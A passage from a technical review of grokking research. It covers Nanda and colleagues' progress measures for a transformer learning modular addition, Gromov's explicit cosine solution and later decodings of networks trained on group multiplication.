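At any point in training, the network gives every candidate answer $c$ a score on each of the $113\times 113$ questions. For one candidate, these scores fill a table $S_c(a,b)$ with a row for each $a$ and a column for each $b$. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the table as a constant plus waves in $a$, waves in $b$ and products of the two. The coefficient of one such product at frequency $k$ is

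$$\frac{4}{p^2}\sum_{a,b} S_c(a,b)\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$$

The other three products (cosine with sine, sine with cosine, sine with sine) work the same way, so the five key frequencies have 20 terms in all. (Elsewhere the paper counts 40, perhaps including the single waves in $a$ and in $b$.)

The restricted loss is the loss computed from the scores that remain after deleting everything in the table except the constant and these 20 terms. The excluded loss is computed after deleting only the key frequencies, and it covers just the training questions.

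Two idealized networks show how the measures differ. The first only rotates, so all of its useful scores are in the 20 terms. Its restricted loss is as low as its ordinary loss, and its excluded loss is 4.73, the same as guessing uniformly. The second is a pure lookup table that gives a score of 20 to the right answer on each training question and 0 to everything else, for a training loss of about $2\times 10^{-7}$. Each stored answer is a single spike, which contains every frequency, so the 20 terms hold very little of the table. Deleting them lowers the right answer's score by only about 0.5 and leaves an excluded loss of about $4\times 10^{-7}$. Keeping only those terms gives a restricted loss of about 4.2, not much better than guessing.

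The averaging that Nanda acknowledged spreads the lookup table's stored answers to other questions. After filtering, the table would rank the right answer first on most questions it never stored, so high accuracy with only the key frequencies doesn't prove that a network has a general method. The loss is more informative because the averaging gives the right answer only a very small lead on those questions.

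Nanda and colleagues tracked two further quantities. One is the Gini coefficient of the Fourier components, calculated for the embedding and for the table that connects neurons to scores. If $x_1\le\dots\le x_n$ are the strengths of the components in increasing order,

$$G=\frac{\sum_i (2i-n-1)\,x_i}{n\sum_i x_i}$$

If five of the 56 frequencies are equally strong and the others are zero, $G=0.91$. (In a paper from the same month, Andrey Gromov measured concentration for each neuron with the inverse participation ratio.) The other quantity is the sum of squared weights.

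### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

The curves for the main network bend at about the same points, and Nanda and colleagues used these to divide training into three phases:

| | Memorization (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat and high | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
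| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficients | Nearly flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |

During memorization, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is fitting its data without the key frequencies that it will use later. During circuit formation, it still answers the training questions correctly but relies more and more on those frequencies. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly in this phase, which suggests that weight decay drives the change. The sum falls sharply during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorized answers that the network no longer needs.

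The jump in test accuracy comes during cleanup, which surprised the researchers. A plausible reason is that the model's scores on an unseen question combine a useful signal from the circuit with noise from memorization. While the noise is larger, the circuit can grow for thousands of steps with little effect on accuracy.

Four more networks with different random starting points went through the same phases. All five finished memorizing by about step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup varied in length. In a two-layer transformer, the excluded loss also changed fairly smoothly before the network generalized.

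### Did the circuit form before the jump?

The excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 steps before test accuracy jumped at about step 9,400, and the strength of each of the five cosine waves in the scores grew gradually. If the circuit had formed only at the jump, for example because a random walk had found it, the excluded loss would have stayed close to the training loss until then and risen abruptly. For these networks, these results are good evidence against Millidge's random walk, and they agree with what Barak and colleagues had found for parities.

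It's also possible that the key frequencies grew early but helped only with the training questions. The excluded loss would still rise in that case, because it covers only those questions. The restricted loss began to fall before the test loss did, which is evidence against this, but leakage from the training answers could explain a small fall. Tracking the ten weighted sums of the neurons would have avoided this problem.

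Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms "well before" grokking. This is slightly too strong, because the restricted loss was still falling during cleanup, and it was mainly during cleanup that the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies. The curves show that the circuit was already contributing to the answers long before the jump, but not that it was finished.

### Weight decay and data

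With weight decay switched off, the network memorized its training set and never generalized. Its excluded loss did not rise either, so the circuit apparently never formed. Among networks that did grok, more weight decay brought the jump forward. (The paper's appendix gives average times of 3,000 steps at $\lambda=0.3$ and 20,000 at $\lambda=3$, which contradicts its own text, and the two numbers look swapped. At $\lambda=1$ the time was 5,000 to 10,000 steps.)

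Dropout could replace weight decay. At dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5, all three runs grokked. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight, never led to grokking. Nanda and colleagues speculate that it favors using few neurons, while the rotation method needs many. But they tried only penalties of 1, 10 and 100. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, saw grokking with a penalty of $5\times 10^{-6}$ on addition modulo 97, in a different architecture. The earlier runs may therefore have failed because the penalty was too strong.

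The claim that grokking requires regularization is best read as applying only to these particular transformers. Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay, and Gromov's networks grokked without any regularization. Nanda and colleagues suggest that slingshots act as a hidden form of regularization in runs like the division one. Many of their own one-layer networks, trained with weight decay, grokked without slingshots.

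The amount of training data mattered as much. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of all pairs did not generalize within 40,000 steps. With 30% to 50% they grokked, and with 60% or more they generalized immediately. The training loss fell at about the same rate in every case.

The modulus also changes the number of examples. At $p=53$, 30% of the table is only about 840 examples, and the network never generalized at $\lambda=1$ but did at $\lambda=5$. At $p=401$, 30% is about 48,000 examples, and the network generalized immediately at each of six weight decays between 0.3 and 8, so there was no delay to study. Nanda and colleagues' explanation is that the weight decay penalty for memorizing grows with the number of examples, while the penalty for the general method does not. Memorizing a small table incurs a small penalty, so it takes stronger weight decay to move the network from memorization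 to the general method.

On five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step, the loss fell in several abrupt drops as the network learned one digit of the answer after another, but training and test loss fell together. With only 700 examples, the test loss lagged far behind the training loss. The same contrast appeared in two other tasks, continuing a repeated sequence and picking out an unusual symbol. Limited data seems to cause the delay, but learning can be abrupt even when data is plentiful.

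### What the measures cannot do

The key frequencies vary from run to run, so the researchers had to train a network to the end before they could compute its restricted and excluded loss at earlier steps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, progress measures are typically retrospective in this way. Nanda and colleagues mention a partial workaround, in which they removed each of the 56 frequencies in turn and took the highest excluded loss. This gave broadly similar curves. The method works without knowing the key frequencies in advance, but it still requires knowing that the network will use waves.

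The measures also apply to only one task, and decoding a network by hand takes a lot of work. They also don't predict when the jump will come. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general threshold at which a growing circuit takes over. For example, their five networks all memorized on the same schedule but generalized at different times. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) similarly criticizes circuit studies in general for describing what a network ends up with without explaining why it takes so long.

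### Other modular operations

The simplest extension keeps the Fourier transform but does not require a decoded algorithm. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97. They measured the strengths of the cosine and sine components, $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$, at each of the $n=48$ frequencies in a layer such as the embedding.

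Fourier Frequency Density is the share of these components that are more than half as strong as the strongest of their type:

$$\text{FFD}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\mu_k}{\max_i\mu_i}>\tfrac12\right]+\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\nu_k}{\max_j\nu_j}>\tfrac12\right]\right)$$

It is low when a few frequencies dominate. Fourier Coefficient Ratio measures the balance between cosines and sines:

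$$\text{FCR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\min\left(\frac{\mu_k}{\nu_k},\frac{\nu_k}{\mu_k}\right)$$

It is 1 when the two are equally strong at every frequency and close to 0 when one type dominates.

In the embedding, the density fell during training on addition and subtraction, while the ratio stayed high. On multiplication the density stayed at 1 and the ratio fell, and on $ab+b$ both fell. On $a^2+ab+b^2$, which doesn't factor into sums or differences of $a$ and $b$, the density didn't change and the network failed to generalize. The two measures therefore help distinguish the representations that different operations produce. They are less useful as early signs, because their curves bend at almost the same time as test accuracy levels off.

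Furuta and colleagues concluded that multiplication uses all frequencies equally, but this may only reflect the order in which they listed the numbers. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. When the numbers are listed in that order, multiplying them means adding their exponents. A cosine and sine pair with a single frequency in the order of powers spreads evenly over all frequencies in the ordinary order, so a network with a few key frequencies could easily look as if it used all of them.

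*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) provides evidence that the order of the answers matters. Sivasankar trained 60 two-layer transformers on modular multiplication and measured how many neurons shared the same strongest frequency. In all 60 networks, the measure reached a fixed threshold earlier when the answers were listed as powers than when they were in ordinary or random order. Listing them as powers also gave higher starting values, but the advantage was still clear, though smaller, after correcting for this. A flat curve can therefore mean that nothing has formed yet or that the researcher has chosen the wrong waves.

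### Measures that need no decoded circuit

Other researchers have looked for measures that don't involve waves. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures a network's complexity by estimating how far its weights can be compressed without losing much performance. On modular multiplication, complexity rose while the network memorized and fell as it generalized. A network without regularization stayed complex and never generalized. These results fit the idea of a cleanup phase, and the measure doesn't require knowing what the cleanup removes.

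Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured information that neurons carry only in combination (synergy) and information that they share (redundancy). They sorted the network's 250 neurons into ten groups to make the calculation feasible. An early peak in synergy appeared in the runs that later grokked and was weaker or short-lived in those that did not. Such a peak would predict grokking, but the evidence comes from a handful of settings, and Clauw and colleagues call for statistical tests before anyone relies on it.

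In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied a network's last layer separately from everything before it. They measured how few dimensions the internal representation could be randomly projected into while flat boundaries still separated the different answers. Fewer dimensions mean a better-organized representation. On addition modulo 113 and other standard grokking tasks, the representation improved gradually before test accuracy jumped, while the last layer was overfitted to the training examples. This supports the claim of hidden progress without relying on the key frequencies or being affected by the averaging problem in the restricted loss. However, the measure shows only that a representation is improving, not what the network is learning to compute.

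### Causes and accompaniments

A measure that changes before the jump in generalization may have nothing to do with it. An earlier version of Sivasankar's paper called agreement among neurons a causal precursor of grokking. Sivasankar withdrew the claim because the experiment had changed weight decay after the neurons agreed but had never changed the agreement itself. In all 179 runs that grokked in the new version, across multiplication and six other families of operations, the network memorized its training set before it generalized, and memorization came earlier on average than the new signal. Anything that changes while a network memorizes will therefore appear to anticipate grokking. The time at which neurons came to agree barely predicted when a run would generalize, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Researchers have since audited other grokking metrics, as in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*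 (2026).

This objection applies less to the excluded loss because it starts to rise only after memorization, and because the ablations show that the finished network needs the frequencies this loss tracks. But the network could need the circuit to produce its answers without the circuit's growth determining when the jump comes. Testing whether the growth determines the timing requires intervening during training.

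Clauw and colleagues trained only the neurons with high synergy and set the others to zero. With strong weight decay, this smaller network grokked sooner than the original. But the neurons they had left out did not perform very differently when trained alone, so the result doesn't establish that synergy was responsible. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and Petzka, 2025) offers a clearer test. Near the onset of generalization, the representations of each class drew together into tight clusters and the weights reached a flat region of the loss. Networks generalized late when the researchers pushed them away from flat regions, but just as well when the researchers prevented clustering, so clustering was not necessary for generalization.

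Lin and Wang raised or lowered weight decay for 500 steps, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalized. They compared almost 240,000 such branches across 70 runs on three tasks, including addition modulo 67. Early in the plateau, the effects had no consistent order. Later, but still before test accuracy improved, stronger increases reliably made generalization come sooner and stronger decreases delayed it. This is direct evidence that weight decay affects when the network generalizes, as Nanda and colleagues had inferred from the falling sum of squared weights. The intervention doesn't isolate the circuit, because weight decay acts on every weight in the network.

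The position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes from grokking that when performance jumps, researchers should look for better internal measures that reveal the steady improvement underneath. This can be difficult even when the right answer has a very simple Fourier form, as in one of Lin and Wang's tasks, where the network had to decide whether two numbers below 48 were both even or both odd. In the four runs they examined, the restricted loss fell only about 50 steps before the test loss, and the excluded loss rose only around the time of generalization. Yet the orderly response to weight decay was already present roughly 4,000 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

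## A network whose solution can be written down, January 2023

Nanda's team had to train a network and decode it before they could measure its progress. On 6 January 2023, shortly before their paper appeared, Andrey Gromov, a physicist at Meta and the University of Maryland, presented a network that needs no decoding because a formula gives its weights. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) provides the formula for weights that add modulo $p$, shows by trigonometry why they work, and reports that ordinary training reaches approximately the same weights. Solvable models of grokking already existed, but this one gave explicit weights for modular addition.

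### Two layers and a square

The network has two layers of weights and no attention heads. Its input is the one-hot list for $a$ followed by the one-hot list for $b$. Each of $N$ hidden neurons holds one weight $U(a)$ for every value of $a$ and one weight $V(b)$ for every value of $b$, so a question simply picks out two stored numbers. The neuron adds them and squares the sum. The score of a candidate answer $c$ is then

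$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{\text{neurons}} W(c)\,\big(U(a)+V(b)\big)^2$$

where $W(c)$ is the neuron's output weight for $c$. The square supplies the multiplication that Nanda's transformer had to get from attention heads and ReLU neurons, because $(x+y)^2$ contains the product $2xy$.

In Gromov's solution, each neuron has one frequency $k$, and all three sets of weights are waves of that frequency:

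$$U(a)=\cos(w_k a+\varphi_1),\quad V(b)=\cos(w_k b+\varphi_2),\quad W(c)=\cos(w_k c+\varphi_3)$$

As before, $w_k=2\pi k/p$. The phases $\varphi_1$, $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$ shift the waves along the number line and differ from neuron to neuron. In a wide network, several neurons share each frequency but have different phases.

### Why the weights add

Let $A=w_k a+\varphi_1$ and $B=w_k b+\varphi_2$. Expanding the square gives

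$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2 = 1+\tfrac12\cos 2A+\tfrac12\cos 2B+\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B)$$

Only $\cos(A+B)$ depends on the sum $a+b$. Multiplying it by the output weight splits it into two waves:

$$\tfrac12\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3\big)+\tfrac12\cos\big(w_k(a+b+c)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2+\varphi_3\big)$$

Gromov now requires that $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$ in every neuron. The phases drop out of the first wave, which becomes $\tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. If $c$ is the right answer, every neuron contributes ½ and the total is $N/2$. If $c$ is wrong, the waves of different frequencies cancel, provided all frequencies are equally common.

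The other terms produce eight more waves per neuron, and each still contains some combination of $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. (Gromov's expansion misprints a few of them, without affecting the result.) If $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are random, these waves are as likely to be positive as negative, so their total grows only like $\sqrt N$. With 500 neurons, the useful signal is 250 and the other waves typically total about 22. The solution is approximate but gets more accurate as the network gets wider. The same weights also work with ReLU neurons if the network is even wider, though Gromov has only numerical evidence for this.

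The result has the same form as the decoded transformer's formula, a sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over frequencies. The main difference is that Gromov's network uses all the frequencies with equal weight, while Nanda's uses five. The loss may be part of the reason. Gromov trained with squared error, with a target score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others. This target contains every frequency at equal strength, so a network with only a few cannot reproduce it. Nanda and Lieberum's network without attention heads also used every frequency, so the architecture may matter too.

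### A small case

Evenly spaced phases can replace random ones, which makes the cancellation exact and easy to check. Take $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$ again, with six neurons at frequency 1. From one neuron to the next, let $\varphi_1$ rise by 60° and $\varphi_2$ fall by 120°, so that $\varphi_3$ falls by 60°. The right answer, 1, gets this score:

| Neuron | $U(3)$ | $V(5)$ | Squared sum | $W(1)$ | Contribution |
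|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.26 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 2 | −0.83 | −0.73 | 2.43 | 0.99 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.22 | 0.46 | −0.62 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.73 | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 6 | −0.07 | 0.96 | 0.78 | −0.37 | −0.28 |
| **Total** | | | | | **3.00** |

The total is $N/2$, matching the derivation. The nearest wrong answers, 0 and 2, each total $3\cos(2\pi/7)$, or about 1.87. Adding six neurons at frequency 2 and six at frequency 3 raises the right answer's total to 9 and brings every wrong answer's total to −1.5.

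The phase condition is essential. If $\varphi_3$ were zero in all six neurons, the scores would be $6\cos(2\pi c/7)$ for every input, and the network would always output 0.

Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) proved in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* that five neurons per frequency are enough, rather than six, if both inputs have the same, evenly spaced phases. Some of the unwanted waves then remain, but they only rescale the useful wave.

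### What training finds

Gromov trained the network on addition modulo 97 with plain gradient descent, using 49% of all pairs at every step and no weight decay, dropout or other regularization. The network grokked. Its training loss fell throughout, while its test loss rose to a peak just before test accuracy jumped.

Gromov compared the trained weights with the formula by measuring $\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$ in each neuron. The values clustered strongly around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. The trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula with random phases, because training can adjust the phases to cancel the unwanted waves better. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron's output phase also closely matches the sum of its input phases in two-layer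 networks trained on a generalized form of modular addition.

Gromov followed the waves during training with the inverse participation ratio, a measure that physicists use to tell whether a wave is concentrated in one place or spread out. If $x_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in a neuron's input weights, the ratio is

$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_k x_k^4}{\left(\sum_k x_k^2\right)^2}$$

The ratio is 1 for a single frequency, 0.2 for five equally strong ones and about 0.02 for 48. Gromov averaged it over all neurons, whereas Nanda and colleagues computed the Gini coefficient for the whole embedding. If every neuron carries a pure wave but the network uses all frequencies equally, the average ratio is 1 and the Gini coefficient is 0. The ratio also doesn't require knowing in advance which frequencies the network will use.

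In a run with AdamW, the ratio rose slowly from the start of training, then faster around the jump in test accuracy. It kept growing quickly after the network reached 100%, then leveled off somewhat below the value for the exact solution. The early rise is consistent with hidden progress, but it is weaker evidence than Nanda's excluded loss, because so much of the growth came during and after the jump. The ratio also doesn't depend on the phases, so it would be just as high for a network of pure waves that always output 0.

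Pruning experiments are a better test of whether the neurons with high ratios do the generalizing. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues, including Gromov, trained the network on half of the table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularization, the network memorized the wrong answers and still got nearly all test questions right. Its neurons fell into a high-ratio group and a low-ratio group. When the researchers removed neurons from the lowest ratio up, the network forgot the wrong answers but kept its test accuracy. Removing neurons from the highest ratio down had the opposite effect. The experiment located memorization in particular neurons, which Nanda and Lieberum had not managed to do in their transformer, but it didn't explain how those neurons store the answers.

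The same result helps answer an objection from Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*. They trained similar networks, in one case modulo 27, and found that some neurons had no periodic pattern although the network had grokked. They describe this as an apparent contradiction of Gromov. But a network can contain non-periodic neurons that it doesn't need for the test questions, and Salah and Yevick did not check whether theirs were needed by removing them.

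Another of their findings fits Gromov's derivation well. Networks with the activation functions $x^3$ and $x^2\,\text{sign}(x)$ failed to grok, while those with $x^2$ and $|x^3|$ succeeded. The first two are odd functions, so they change sign when $x$ does. An odd function applied to $\cos A+\cos B$ cannot produce the wave $\cos(A+B)$ that the solution needs.

### Does grokking need regularization?

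Gromov's run conflicts with the August 2022 post, which treated regularization as necessary for grokking. Nanda's transformer never generalized without weight decay. But the two experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the conflict.

Nanda trained on 30% of the pairs and Gromov on 49%. Gromov found that regularization and optimizers such as AdamW made grokking happen sooner and with less data. With plain gradient descent on around 20% of the pairs, Gromov saw no grokking, but could not tell whether it was impossible or just extremely slow. Nanda may therefore have needed regularization only because data was scarce. Training Nanda's transformer on half of the pairs without weight decay would test this directly.

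The loss function also matters. With the usual logarithmic loss (cross-entropy), a network that already answers every training question correctly can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores larger, without learning anything new. Squared error doesn't allow this because its targets are fixed. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that training on grokking tasks without regularization leads to rounding errors in the formula that turns scores into probabilities, and that these errors prevent grokking. When they replaced the formula with a more stable one, networks grokked without regularization. This explains how cross-entropy can make weight decay look essential, but it doesn't establish what went wrong in Nanda's run.

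The third difference is architecture, and Gromov's choice of a square activation probably helped a great deal. Pearce and colleagues trained a ReLU network of nearly the same shape and found that it did not generalize on modular addition even with weight decay. To make it generalize, they had to split at least one of its weight tables into a product of two. In Salah and Yevick's experiments, mixing a linear term into the square delayed generalization, and a larger linear share delayed it longer. Weight decay is therefore neither always necessary nor always sufficient for grokking.

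Gromov's result shows that grokking doesn't need explicit regularization, but it leaves open a need for implicit regularization, a preference built into the training process. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* argues that implicit regularization can also induce grokking. A shrinking weight norm is an unlikely cause in Gromov's run, since the norms began to grow when test accuracy did. Boursier and colleagues explain the delay by a slow decrease in norm under weight decay, so their theorem does not cover this run.

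Doshi and colleagues' experiments suggest a more limited role for weight decay. Their network generalized without it, but adding it turned memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. The network then gave the true answers even to training questions with wrong labels, so its training accuracy fell from 100% to about 65%. This network needed weight decay to remove memorized answers, a process that resembles Nanda's cleanup phase, but not to learn to add.

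Gromov's brief explanation of grokking, which the paper describes as "banal", is that once the training loss is low enough, the network can reduce it further only by learning the right features. This resembles Shah's suggestion from 2022, and likewise doesn't explain why memorizing should stop reducing the loss at that point, or why training should arrive at cosines. Later papers, including *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), studied the second question using the same kind of squared network.

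### What Gromov took from the transformer

Gromov cites the August 2022 post and summarizes it in one paragraph, mentioning that the transformer's algorithm can be reverse-engineered before turning to the post's claims about regularization and data. His derivation doesn't use the transformer's weights, key frequencies or ablations. A reader who knows the formula for a product of two cosines can check it without knowing Nanda's work. The decoded algorithm is therefore neither a premise of Gromov's argument nor evidence for it.

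This settles what the argument depends on, but not where the idea for the cosine weights came from, which Gromov does not explain. The sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ had appeared in the post almost five months earlier, and it may well have prompted the search for a cleaner example. But the circles that Power and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had plotted also suggested waves, and a physicist would naturally try a Fourier transform on anything periodic. The one-paragraph citation fits either explanation.

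Two networks with different architectures, losses and optimizers ended up computing the same expression. This makes it less likely that the decoded algorithm, at least as a description of the final scores, was peculiar to one transformer.

### Grokking as a phase transition

Theorists can calculate with Gromov's model because it can be written down. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) was the most ambitious early use of it. The post had used "phase change" loosely, but Rubin and colleagues meant a phase transition in the physicist's sense. In a first-order transition, such as vapor condensing into water, a second stable state appears at a distance from the first, and the material jumps from one to the other instead of changing gradually.

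They trained Gromov's network, in theory, with weight decay and random noise at every step, until its weights settled into a stable probability distribution. Shifting the inputs, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the structure of the addition table unchanged. Rubin and colleagues used these symmetries to treat each frequency separately. Let $x$ be the squared strength of one frequency in a neuron's weights, which is the same for both inputs in the stable states. How improbable a given $x$ is (its negative log-probability) is then proportional to

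$$p\left(x-g\,x^2+\frac{\gamma}{3}x^3\right)$$

The first term is ordinary weight decay, which favors $x=0$. The second is the benefit of using the frequency to predict answers. Its size $g$ grows as the noise falls and shrinks as the network learns more of the task. The third is a penalty that Rubin and colleagues added. Without it, the weights could grow forever.

When $g$ is small, $x=0$ is the most likely value and neurons carry no waves. Once $g$ exceeds $2\sqrt{\gamma/3}$, the most likely value jumps far from zero. But as some neurons make the jump, less of the task remains to be learned, so $g$ falls back and the other neurons stay near zero. The result is a mixture of the two groups, like droplets forming in vapor. In a calculation with $p=401$ and 1,000 neurons, the mixture existed for noise levels between about 0.227 and 0.175. Over that range, the error fell by 30%.

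In this theory, the jump happens as the noise, the width or the amount of data changes, not as training continues. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues also assumed that the network trains on the entire table, which leaves no examples for testing. They simulated a delay in time with a different model, in which a network learns a cubic polynomial, and cited Gromov's experiments for the delay in modular addition. The theory therefore explains why waves might appear abruptly, but not why they appear long after the network has fitted its training data.

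It recovers the cosine form of Gromov's input weights. The phase condition does not appear, because the calculation averages over the output weights. Each of Gromov's neurons uses a single frequency, but here the extra penalty acts on each frequency separately, so nothing restricts a neuron to one.

Rubin and colleagues take from Gromov both the network and the experiments showing that it groks. They cite Nanda and colleagues for suggesting a connection with phase transitions, but the calculation doesn't use the transformer's algorithm.

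### From addition to polynomials

Gromov's solution also works for sums of any two functions, $f_1(a)+f_2(b)$, such as $a^2+b^2$, if $f_1(a)$ replaces $a$ and $f_2(b)$ replaces $b$ in the weights. In 2023, Gromov had no formula for multiplication, although the network could learn it. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), from the same group, provides one. Writing the nonzero numbers as powers of one fixed number turns multiplication into addition modulo $p-1$, so the cosine solution applies, with a separate neuron to handle zero. In networks trained on multiplication modulo 97, the neurons had pure waves once the researchers reordered the numbers this way. This supports the suspicion that Furuta and colleagues' result for multiplication reflects the order of the numbers, though their networks were transformers.

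For a sum of $S$ numbers, the paper replaces the square with the power $S$, which produces a wave in the whole sum along with many unwanted ones. The number of unwanted waves grows exponentially with $S$, and so does the network width needed to make them negligible. Combining the two solutions gives a network for any polynomial, in which one part computes each product and another adds the results. With calculated weights, such networks gave the correct answer for every input on $2a^4b+a^2b^2+3ab^3$ and two similar polynomials, which standard networks fail to learn by training.

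The researchers conjecture that standard networks can learn a function if it has the form $h(g_1(a)+g_2(b))$, where each input contributes separately to a single sum. They trained two-layer networks on half of the table modulo 97, first on functions of this form and then with one extra term that breaks it:

| Function | Test accuracy | Extra term | Test accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4a+b^2)^3$ | 100% | $+\,ab$ | 2.27% |
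| $(2a+3b)^4$ | 100% | $-\,a^2$ | 3.93% |
| $(5a^3+2b^4)^2$ | 100% | $-\,b$ | 72.32% |

The networks fitted their training data perfectly in all six cases. The last result shows that the boundary is not always sharp, although the same function with the extra term reached only 2.64% modulo 23. The conjecture is unproven and comes entirely from Gromov's formula and these training runs. The paper cites the decoded transformer only as related work.

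## Later corrections to the reverse-engineered algorithm, 2023 to 2026

Gromov's network and Nanda's transformer both end with a sum of cosines, but they multiply in different ways. Researchers who decoded more networks after January 2023 mostly confirmed the waves and the form of the scores, but they revised the account of the step in between, where the two inputs combine.

### Matrices in place of angles

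A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a circle or the permutations of a few objects. Addition modulo $p$ is a group too. In February 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the Fourier multiplication algorithm is one case of a method that works for any finite group. The method uses a representation $\rho$, which assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition, the matrix of $a$ at frequency $k$ is a rotation:

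$$\rho(a)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos w_k a & -\sin w_k a\\ \sin w_k a & \cos w_k a\end{pmatrix}$$

The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c$ is the right answer. For rotations, the trace equals $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is twice Nanda's formula.

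The six permutations of three objects are a small example. Let $b$ swap the objects in places 2 and 3, and let $a$ then swap those in places 1 and 2. Together they move the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. These six permutations are also the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, so each has a 2×2 matrix that rotates or reflects the triangle. The trace is 2 for the identity, −1 for a rotation by 120° or 240°, and 0 for a reflection. The right answer therefore scores 2, and no other candidate scores more than 0.

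Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with 128 ReLU neurons and no attention on the 120 permutations of five objects, and it grokked. Its scores depended mainly on the sign representation, which records only whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation, which uses 4×4 matrices. The traces of these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Removing the standard representation's product $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons raised the loss from $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, above the 4.79 of uniform guessing.

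As in the original decoding, multiplication was the least well explained step. Chughtai and colleagues could trace it neuron by neuron for the signs $s$ and $t$ of the two inputs. Four ReLU neurons can compute $|s+t|-|s-t|$, which equals $2st$ when $s$ and $t$ are each 1 or −1. For the 4×4 matrices, they found the product in the activations but did not show how the neurons computed it.

They also trained networks on six other groups, including addition modulo 113, and concluded that all the networks used the method. Their results for modular addition are less clear. When they kept only the predicted products in the transformers' neurons, the average loss was 0.02, compared with an ordinary test loss of $2.7\times10^{-7}$, so at least some of those networks must have relied on something that the description leaves out.

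### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) decoded the same kind of network on permutations but reached a different conclusion about its method. They explained the neurons by cosets and, apart from the signs, found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the permutations that leave place 1 alone. Combining each of its members with the same fixed permutation gives a coset. In this example, each coset contains the permutations that send place 1 to one particular place.

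With three objects, a neuron can test whether the combined permutation sends place 1 to place 3. This happens exactly when $b$ sends place 1 to some place that $a$ then sends to place 3. For $b$, the neuron stores 1, 0 or −1 when $b$ sends place 1 to place 1, 2 or 3, respectively. For $a$, it stores −1, 0 or 1 when $a$ sends place 1, 2 or 3, respectively, to place 3. The two values add to zero only if the places match.

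In the example above, $b$ leaves place 1 unchanged (value 1) and $a$ leaves place 3 unchanged (value 1). The sum is 2, so the neuron fires and raises the scores of all answers that don't send 1 to 3. A similar neuron for "1 to 2" gets $1-1=0$ and doesn't fire. Since a ReLU removes negative sums, the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect the other mismatches. Enough such tests identify the answer.

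The two methods are hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose a network scores each candidate by how many of the three places it sends to the same destination as the right answer:

| Candidate | Trace | Matching places |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 3 |
| Each of the three swaps | 0 | 1 |
| No change | −1 | 0 |
| The reverse cycle | −1 | 0 |

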